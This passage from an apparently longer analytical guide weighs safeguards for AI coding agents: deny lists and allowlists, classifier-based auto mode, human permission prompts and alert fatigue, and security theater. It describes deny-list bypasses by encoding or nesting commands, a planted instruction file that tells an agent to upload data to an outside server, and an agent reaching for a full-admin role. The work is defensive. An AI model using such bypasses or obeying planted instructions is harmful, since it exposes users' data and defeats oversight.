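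On 21 July 2025, Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* described how a hijacked agent could get past Cursor's deny list by encoding a command, nesting it inside another, putting it in a script or changing its punctuation in ways the shell ignores. Backslash sells a competing security product, but Cursor acknowledged the problems. According to Backslash, Cursor first replied that users could have written more complete lists. Backslash answered that no list could be complete, because every listed command has infinitely many unlisted versions that do the same thing.

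Better software could have closed some of these gaps, for example by removing the extra punctuation before comparing the text. Scripts are harder to handle, because the harness would have to work out what a whole program will do. Cursor dropped the deny list, and its *Changelog* for version 1.3 lists the removal "in favor of allowlists" as a security improvement.

The allowlist also had a flaw. Before version 1.3, an attacker could bypass it by nesting a command, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. Version 1.3 fixed this, but Cursor later wrote in *Agent Security* that it did not consider the allowlist a security control and that bypasses might be possible.

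By 2026, Cursor combined several safeguards. Its recommended mode runs allowlisted commands immediately, puts other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to a classifier. Users can also describe in plain English what the classifier should block, such as every command that changes a particular cloud service. These instructions serve the deny list's original purpose and could catch commands that a fixed pattern would miss, but the classifier can make mistakes. The current version of Cursor's *Agent Security* describes such modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

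### Keeping rules useful

A single broad allow rule can cancel much of another safeguard's value. Suppose a classifier catches 83% of the dangerous actions it checks, but half of all dangerous actions are Python commands that an allow rule approves before they reach the classifier. The classifier then catches only about 42% of all dangerous actions, although its miss rate on the actions it checks hasn't changed.

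Auto mode avoids this by setting aside rules that are too broad, but the harness needs a list to identify them. That list is itself a deny list, and Anthropic concedes the usual weakness, that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

Allowlists also tend to grow. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. Approving a single chained command can add up to five rules. Each rule stays until someone removes it, even if the project no longer needs the command.

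Old or misspelled deny rules fail less visibly. The name Claude Code displays for a tool can differ from the name its rules require, so a rule copied from the screen may match nothing. Claude Code warns about unknown tool names when it starts, but it skips this check for names that contain an underscore or an asterisk. A rule that never blocks anything may be aimed at a rare danger, or it may not work. Running a harmless command that the rule should block will show whether it works.

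Writing precise rules also takes time. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes writing more than 80 allow patterns and spending a week adjusting their punctuation. The prompts continued, and the developer replaced the patterns with one broad allowance. A builder who counts only the computing that fixed rules require will miss this labour, and may also overestimate how long users will keep the precise version. Sandboxes have the same problem because, as Anthropic notes, each new capability needs configuring.

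### Removing a permission to see what breaks

One way to find excess permissions is to remove one and check whether the agent can still do its work. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this test to find malicious instructions in the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project.

In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, while an instruction file tells it to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server. The test then works as follows:

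1. A language model turns the instructions into a list of separate permissions.
2. The agent performs the task in a sandbox that grants all of them.
3. The agent starts again from the original files with one permission removed. This step repeats for each permission.
4. The same functional tests check the result of every run.

If the renamed function passes its tests even when the agent can't reach the server, the task didn't need the connection. The system then flags the instruction file as suspicious. The tests have to come from someone other than the file's author, because an attacker could otherwise define the upload as part of the task.

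Removing a permission sometimes changes nothing because another one grants the same access. For example, an agent that loses permission to read one file may still have permission to read the whole folder. Shi and colleagues therefore compare the access that the two sandboxes allow, and draw a conclusion only if the removal reduced it.

The system flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Each file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. If one file in 1,000 were malicious and these rates held, only about 3% of flagged files would be malicious.

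A builder could use the same method to trim an allowlist. With 80 allow rules, each test task would need 81 runs, and more if the agent's results vary from run to run. The findings would apply only to the tasks tested, so a permission the agent needs once a quarter could look unnecessary. For such a permission, the builder can replace the allow rule with one that prompts the user, which keeps the capability available without approving every use in advance.

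## Human approval and alert fatigue

With a permission prompt, a person decides whether an action runs, and people miss dangerous actions too. Their miss rate also changes as they see more prompts. Someone who has already clicked "approve" 499 times may have stopped reading, while a text rule checks every command the same way.

### One dangerous command per session

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people approve dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic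 then compared the testers with auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and people alone caught six, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
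| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier catches 800 (88%) of the 910 commands that testers approved, but testers catch only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 that the classifier misses. Adding human approval to the classifier therefore lowers the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the misses had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, or 13.6%. The correlation between the two sets of misses is only 0.09, but the highest possible value with miss rates this far apart is 0.14.

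With only six catches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The range would be wider if many testers saw the same command, because the classifier's 116 misses might then come from just a few commands.

The table applies to a stack in which either the person or the classifier can block a command. If the person can overrule the classifier, the system stops only the commands that both refuse, here 137, or 13%. People would probably take more care with a command that a classifier had flagged, but they might still approve many. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. In one version, a model screened 18 actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's instructions. Users approved those seven 46% of the time.

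In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. If the timing of that command wasn't random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

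The experiment has other limits. Testers had nothing at stake, and a developer protecting a company database might read more carefully. Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement also gives no false-positive rate for the testers. Someone who refused every prompt would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands, so a catch rate alone can't show how well people tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Still, it would take a lot of bias to produce the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

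### Approval in everyday work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't by itself show that they are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, a far higher share than for permission prompts. Users are likely to have an opinion about a plan because it concerns what they want to build, whereas a permission prompt interrupts that work with a question about something else.

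Developers reported a similar difference in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review was a poor predictor of careful review of permissions.

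Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. The percentages are rough because developers reported their own behavior and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

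Other studies also describe people focusing on their main task more than on safety. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people jobs such as choosing the best applicant for a position, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. Li and colleagues argue that people who delegate a job tend to check whether it is done and forget to check whether it is safe. Participants saw no permission prompts, so the 8.6% does not measure how often people catch an attack when asked to approve an action.

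Many users go further and switch prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad ones for programs such as Python. Sixty-two percent of users had either bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

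If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when approval prompts are on, and a quarter of sessions bypass the prompts, then approval catches about 10% of dangerous commands overall, assuming they are equally common in both kinds of session. Allow rules would lower this rate further.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt lacked the information they needed to judge the action, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports involved both. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

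### What repetition does to reviewers

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public software projects. They ordered the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

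The agents received updates during the study, so reviewers might have had good reason to approve more of their code. The same projects approved less human-written code over the period, which rules out a general loosening of standards but would also be expected if the agents were improving. Better evidence for habituation is that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval, while the date contributed little. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more.

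A code reviewer may spend a long time on one submission, whereas a permission prompt takes seconds to answer and may appear dozens of times in an hour. The study shows how code reviewers changed over months, but we can't use it to estimate how often people approve commands they should reject.

### When danger is common

When dangerous commands are rare, people have little reason to read carefully, because almost every careful reading ends in an approval. They do much better when they expect threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a public browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them.

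That is nearly five times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. The participants, commands and time limits all differed, so the higher share of threats can't explain the whole difference. Players also knew that their goal was to catch threats, while Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code.

| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
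| Lasting changes to settings | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Data theft or running outside code | Sending data to an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Reading beyond the task | Opening a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players did best on commands that a deny list could easily match. In a system that already has such a list, human approval therefore adds less than its overall catch rate suggests.

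The most frequently missed threat was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Players missed three threats hidden behind familiar script names 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run outside code. When a command only names a script, people can't tell from the command what the script does, even if that information is a few lines away.

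Suspicion also led players to block safe commands. Players blocked a harmless change to an internal software source 59% of the time and a routine deletion of build output 45% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

The game provides little evidence about fatigue, since an average run had only about ten decisions. Miss rates did rise towards the end of runs, but Wauters notes that players may have been rushing to finish before time ran out.

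### Alerts in clinics and security teams

Medical researchers have studied this problem for much longer, because software that checks prescriptions and recommends care can interrupt a clinician several times per patient. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders, while acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%.

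For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If the additional reminders caused this drop and it stays the same size, two reminders would produce 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, three would produce 1.47 times as many, and four only 1.37 times as many. The fourth reminder would then have negative marginal value, at least if every acceptance is equally useful.

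The study was observational, so differences between the clinicians' patients may explain some of the drop, and many refusals were probably correct. But the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which suggests that the alerts matter more than the overall workload. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

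Ancker and colleagues did not find that clinicians gradually stopped responding to new reminders. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline, and that one was for flu vaccination, which is seasonal. However, they cite a trial in which responses to alerts about clinical studies fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation may depend on the kind of alert, so the steep fall in Anthropic's experiment may not appear everywhere.

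*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, found that alerts had mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them, the equivalent of bypass mode. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described opening a patient's record for a specific purpose and dismissing an unrelated alert, much as a developer dismisses a permission prompt.

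Security analysts face a lower base rate than most clinicians. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) notes that intrusion-detection systems often have false-alarm rates above 95%. It describes an experiment in which 51 people each judged 50 alerts about suspicious pairs of logins, such as one from London and another from Moscow half an hour later. One randomly chosen group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, while the other saw seven real and 43 false.

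On average, participants judged 75% of alerts correctly in the first group and 76% in the second, so the rarity of real alerts didn't reduce overall accuracy. But if people were equally accurate on real alerts and false alarms, about 75% of the alerts they passed on for investigation would be real in the first group, and only about 34% in the second. The median participant finished in 15.6 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens over a full shift.

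*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, which argued that false alarms had no significant effect on the security operations it examined. This may not hold for permission prompts, because alarms are an analyst's main task, whereas developers see prompts as interruptions.

### Fewer prompts and better ones

A new approval rule can reduce the number of dangerous actions that people catch. Suppose people catch 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's experiment. With 50 prompts per session and ten dangerous actions per 1,000 sessions, they catch 1.7 of the ten. A new rule then raises the number of prompts per session to 200 and shows them five more dangerous actions per 1,000 sessions. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly across the prompts, the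 average catch rate falls to 8%, and people catch 1.2 of the 15. To catch as many as before, the rule would have to more than double the number of dangerous actions that people see.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a similar effect with 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. Real reviewers are also far from perfect even at the start.

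In the same simulation, an attacker could exploit the tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the system sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with 50 and began to succeed only after about 100.

Evidence from people is less clear. In Yan's 113-participant experiment, those who reviewed all 18 actions individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Those who reviewed only the ten that a model sent them blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts brought no visible improvement. A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, saw about 11 prompts each, and blocked only about 40%. However, the study took participants about 11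 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to build up.

Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before it retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. Removing those alerts could produce this drop even if pharmacists read the rest no more carefully. If they accept seven of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept seven of the remaining 50, or 14%. Having fewer alerts still saves them time. To tell whether attention has improved, a builder has to compare how people respond to the same kind of dangerous request before and after the cut.

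*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also assumes a model of fatigue, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the important ones. An approval step that prompts users about harmless file edits but allows an unusual network connection without review would waste the attention saved by showing fewer prompts.

There is more direct support for changing what a prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on browser warnings and permission screens. That research found that few people read or understand the permissions an app requests at installation, and that people tend to accept consent requests that look familiar. It also found that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design.

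They then tested four designs with 80 volunteers, 20 per design, who each judged six harmless and six dangerous requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

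| What the prompt shows | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, though the consequence summary was also quicker to read. Some of the gain may have come from people being more suspicious, since they also refused more harmless requests (14.2% with the summary, 8.3% with the short description). Half of the requests were dangerous, so these catch rates are probably higher than they would be with the same prompts in ordinary use.

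Other findings support giving people something concrete to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the task and are easy to verify.

Better prompts take time to read, so a builder can't use them for everything. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a person who spent 33 seconds on each would read for about nine hours per dangerous request. If a classifier or sandbox handled the routine requests and raised that share to one in 20, that would fall to 11 minutes. Auto mode is a step in this direction, and according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic still recommends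 that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

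## Security theater and false confidence

A permission prompt that nobody reads still reassures people who assume someone is reading it. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such measures security theater because they make people feel safer without making them safer. Critics use the term for AI safeguards that don't work, but effective safeguards can also create false confidence if people respond by taking more risks.

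### Schneier's questions and his concession

Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes an example in which a uniformed guard in an office building checks visitors' photo IDs. The check looks like security, but nobody has explained how confirming that a visitor has a photo ID protects the building.

Schneier (2003), in *Beyond Fear*, gives five questions for judging a security measure. Take a filter that scans incoming messages for an agent that reads and sends email:

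1. What are you protecting? The contents of the mailbox, and the user's control over what goes out in their name.
2. What are the risks? A stranger could send a message with planted instructions to forward private mail.
3. How well does the measure reduce those risks? That depends on how many planted instructions the filter catches that the agent would otherwise have followed.
4. What new risks does it create? The user may stop checking what the agent sends.
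5. What does it cost? Money, delay and some harmless messages that never reach the agent.

Schneier then asks whether the reduction in risk is worth the new risks and the costs. A vendor's catch rate helps answer only one of the five questions.

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defended some security theater. Schneier had visited a maternity ward where babies wore ankle tags that set off an alarm at the door. Abductors took about one baby in 375,000 in the United States, so even if tags cost $1 per baby (an invented price) and prevented every abduction, each one prevented would cost $375,000. Schneier thought the tags were mainly there to calm mothers while doctors took their babies away for tests. He considered this worthwhile because the mothers' fear was far greater than the danger, but he warned that theater does harm when people feel safer than they are. But in *Is Aviation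 Security Mostly for Show?* (2009), he argued that leaders should address people's feelings directly and not through theater.

Reassurance is a poor reason to add a safeguard to an AI agent, because most users already feel safe. Li and colleagues asked people to work with a compromised agent. Of these participants, 97% trusted AI agents and 75% felt confident that they could spot AI risks, but only 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

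The ankle tags also show that "theater" is ambiguous. They may stop an occasional abduction, but Schneier calls them theater because their main purpose is to reassure. The ID check is theater because it protects nothing. A guardrail that critics call theater because of why companies buy it could still have high marginal value. If the critics mean that it protects nothing, a test can refute that claim.

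### The case that guardrails are theater

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a contest that collected over 600,000 attack prompts. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that guardrails, meaning models that classify another model's inputs and outputs, don't protect companies and probably make them overconfident. He recommends sandboxes and tight permissions, so evidence that those work doesn't contradict his argument.

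His argument starts with the number of possible attacks. He puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at a one followed by a million zeroes. A guardrail that catches 99% of them would still miss a one followed by 999,998 zeroes.

The arithmetic is right, but it is a poor measure of how hard an attack is. The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on the share that get through, not on how many prompts exist. If 1% get through, the first success takes about 100 attempts on average. A harness can also limit the attempts. Auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row, so if attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1% success rate would succeed in only about 3% of sessions. One reader of Schulhoff's post compared this to social engineering, where a target becomes suspicious after about three failed tricks. The limit slows attackers who can start new sessions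 or practise on their own copy of the product, but it doesn't stop them.

Schulhoff's criticism of vendors' tests is much stronger. Vendors usually test a guardrail on a fixed set of prompts designed to attack other models. Schulhoff took part in Nasr and colleagues' study, in which adaptive attacks beat most of the defences, so he has good evidence that fixed tests overstate protection against determined attackers. People in the industry also told him that vendors rely heavily on results in English, even though translating an attack is a well-known way to get past a filter.

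Schulhoff also says that guardrails don't discourage attackers, because participants in live contests kept going even when a guardrail slowed them down. But people join these contests to break guardrails, and a criminal with many possible targets might move on to an easier one. He also says that defensive instructions in the prompt don't work at all, but a refusal prompt did help against the low-budget attack in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests.

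There is less evidence about why companies buy guardrails. Schulhoff describes a security chief who watches a vendor's automated attacks succeed and then buys the same vendor's guardrail, but he calls this account "somewhat speculative". A company might also plausibly buy one to satisfy its auditors, since Schneier warns that people often adopt security measures for non-security reasons and notes elsewhere that ankle tags help a hospital defend itself in court. Neither writer gives figures for guardrail purchases. A smoke detector that a landlord installs only to pass an inspection still detects smoke, and a company's motive for buying a guardrail likewise wouldn't determine how much protection it provides.

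*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text.

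David C warns builders about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and about filters for known bad phrases, since attackers can always rephrase. But he advises them to consider products whose makers understand how they reduce the risk. He also expects attackers to need several tries, so builders could spot an attack early in logs of failed tool calls. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a poor use for a language model.

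### Accidents and partial protection

Schulhoff's argument concerns attackers, but agents also cause damage when nobody is attacking them. Willison (2026) treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate safety problems. The unlimited supply of attack prompts doesn't matter for accidental damage, because an overeager agent isn't trying thousands of phrasings to get past a filter. In one case, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it.

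Schulhoff also concedes that attacks are no concern in 99% of deployments, such as chatbots without tools and agents that run code in a sandbox with no access to outside data. Even a perfect guardrail would add little there, because an attack could do little harm. His example of a real danger is an assistant that can read and send email, which is more like the agents that most need safeguards.

Some guardrails of the kind Schulhoff criticises do make attacks less successful in tests. Codex's Auto-review cut attack success by more than two thirds in Trajectory Labs' test, though the test did not use attacks adapted to it.

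Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

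This comparison favours auto mode, but it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, flagged cases of serious unrequested harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the result. These flagging rates are invented, and Anthropic doesn't report the real ones. Manual sessions could also look worse than they should if people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work.

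### How a working safeguard can raise risk

Suppose a new safeguard halves the share of dangerous actions that get through. If users respond by giving the agent twice as much unsupervised work, the same number get through as before. The calculation is:

expected harm = dangerous actions attempted × joint miss rate × average harm per miss

Longer runs and more tasks increase the number of dangerous actions attempted, and dropping another check increases the share that gets through. Suppose an allowlist stops 60% of dangerous actions and a new classifier independently catches 80%, so together they miss 8%. If the team then removes the allowlist because the classifier seems good enough, the miss rate rises to 20%. That is half of the original 40%, but the team has lost more than a third of the improvement it expected. If the classifier had instead replaced a careful reviewer who missed only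 15%, the miss rate would have risen from 15% to 20%.

People can also increase the average harm by trusting the agent with more important systems. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares this to a climber whose chalk helps her get higher before she falls. The argument assumes that safety measures only delay an inevitable failure until the system is more powerful, so its conclusion doesn't follow if a safeguard prevents some failures altogether.

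A safeguard's benefit is canceled if the amount of work grows by a factor equal to the old miss rate divided by the new one, assuming the mix of tasks stays the same. For a switch to auto mode, that factor depends on who was checking before. The table uses the classifier's 11% miss rate from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers and its 17% miss rate on real overeager actions.

| Previous check | Previous miss rate | Break-even increase at 11% | Break-even increase at 17% |
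|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.1 times | 5.9 times |
| Reviewers like Anthropic's testers | 86.4% | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| Careful reviewer (invented) | 20% | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

Claude's runs between interruptions are nine times longer than under manual approval, the previous default. Removing permission prompts lengthens runs even if people delegate the same tasks. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so part of the increase comes from the product's design and not from users' trust. Nine times as much work would more than cancel the benefit of replacing either kind of reviewer in the table, but longer runs don't show that the amount of work grew that much.

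Business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes, which is a better but still rough guide to the amount of work. If dangerous actions also rose by 25%, moving from the testers' miss rate to the classifier's would still cut expected harm by 84%. With the same increase, replacing the careful reviewer in the table with the classifier would cut expected harm by 31% at a classifier miss rate of 11%, but raise it by 6% at 17%.

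### Evidence of risk compensation

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when something makes an activity safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) traces the idea to a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, which linked seat-belt laws to more aggressive driving, and to Wilde's 1982 theory that people try to keep their risk at a preferred level. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also uses seat belts to argue that safety features in AI can lead to riskier behaviour. But *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, says later work disproved Peltzman's results.

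A more recent study, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023), observed more than 4,500 encounters in Paris in which an experimenter, masked or unmasked, asked a pedestrian for directions. Pedestrians came one to four centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. The researchers found that masks would still reduce the overall risk even if they only halved the risk of infection and people came 15 centimetres closer.

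The evidence on face masks is less clear. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In most laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or more. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and visited restaurants more, but didn't establish whether this increased infections overall. A builder therefore can't assume that users will cancel out a safeguard's benefit, or that they won't respond to it.

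For AI agents, the evidence is mostly indirect. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic research in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The difference could reflect growing trust, or people who like automatic approval may use the product more. In either case, the research compares users by experience, so it doesn't measure the effect of having a safeguard. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have replaced step-by-step approval with general supervision.

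Trust based on experience can still be misplaced. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that people may become overconfident because the conditions that cause failures rarely occur in everyday use. Even if every session were equally risky, 200 sessions without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate as high as about 1.5%.

Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently by making it seem transparent. This is direct evidence that a visible safeguard can raise confidence, but more trust doesn't always lead people to delegate more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They might treat a classifier's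 approval the same way.

Some customers Anthropic interviewed now give their agents more autonomy. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, said that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours and that the company no longer depends on hand-written allowlists. But the Nuro engineer returns to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code, and an engineer at Gusto checks each call himself when working on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so we can't tell from their accounts how common either practice is.

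We lack a comparison of similar users with and without a new safeguard that measures how much they delegate, which other checks they drop and how much harm results. The launch of auto mode might make one possible, because it became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 while enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Yan, Bayham and colleagues made a similar comparison using the different dates of mask orders.

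### What a safeguard promises and what users believe

Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and isn't a replacement for review on sensitive operations. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic also closed one bypass report, saying that auto mode is a convenience feature and isolation is the real boundary.

Other statements sound more confident. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic told users that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked", although the classifier had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its own experiment. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's setup instructions tell the agent to run an outside package that secretly steals data.

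The difference between these messages matters more now that auto mode is the default, because people have less reason to read about a feature they didn't turn on themselves. Users who start in auto mode by default get a notice with a link to the documentation, and terminal users see that notice only once.

People who underestimate a safeguard's miss rate can delegate too much to an agent. Suppose a user will tolerate one missed dangerous action a year and believes that the classifier misses 1% of them. That user might delegate enough work for the agent to attempt 100 dangerous actions a year. If the classifier actually misses 17%, 17 of those actions would get through. Builders can check whether users underestimate the miss rate by asking them what they think it is and comparing their answers with the measured rate.

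### Telling theater from weak protection

A record of specific catches is good evidence that a safeguard does something. For example, if a safeguard blocks an agent's request for full administrative control, anyone can compare that request with what the user asked for. A dashboard that shows only thousands of "threats blocked" is much weaker evidence, because many of those blocks could be false positives or attacks that would have failed anyway.

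A company selling weak but real protection should be able to say which danger it reduces, by how much, and whether the attackers in its tests could adapt. In Schneier's experience, people who won't disclose the details of a security system are usually embarrassed by them. Withholding test cases is reasonable, however, because a vendor that has seen them can tune its product to pass. Apollo kept some of its attacks from Anthropic for this reason, but Anthropic still published the results.

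A safeguard that protects against one danger can be theater against another. A phrase filter might stop attacks that people copy from the internet but do nothing against a skilled attacker, so it is theater if a company buys it to stop skilled attackers. Adding any number of similar filters might not help either. In a comment on OscarD's post about defence in depth, Chris Leong points out that six children standing in front of a tank are not six layers of defence.

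False confidence shows up in what people do after they install a safeguard. If a team adds a filter and soon afterward gives its agent access to a production database, the team should be able to name the test result that justified granting access. Otherwise, it is relying on protection it hasn't measured.

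## How to test one safeguard's contribution

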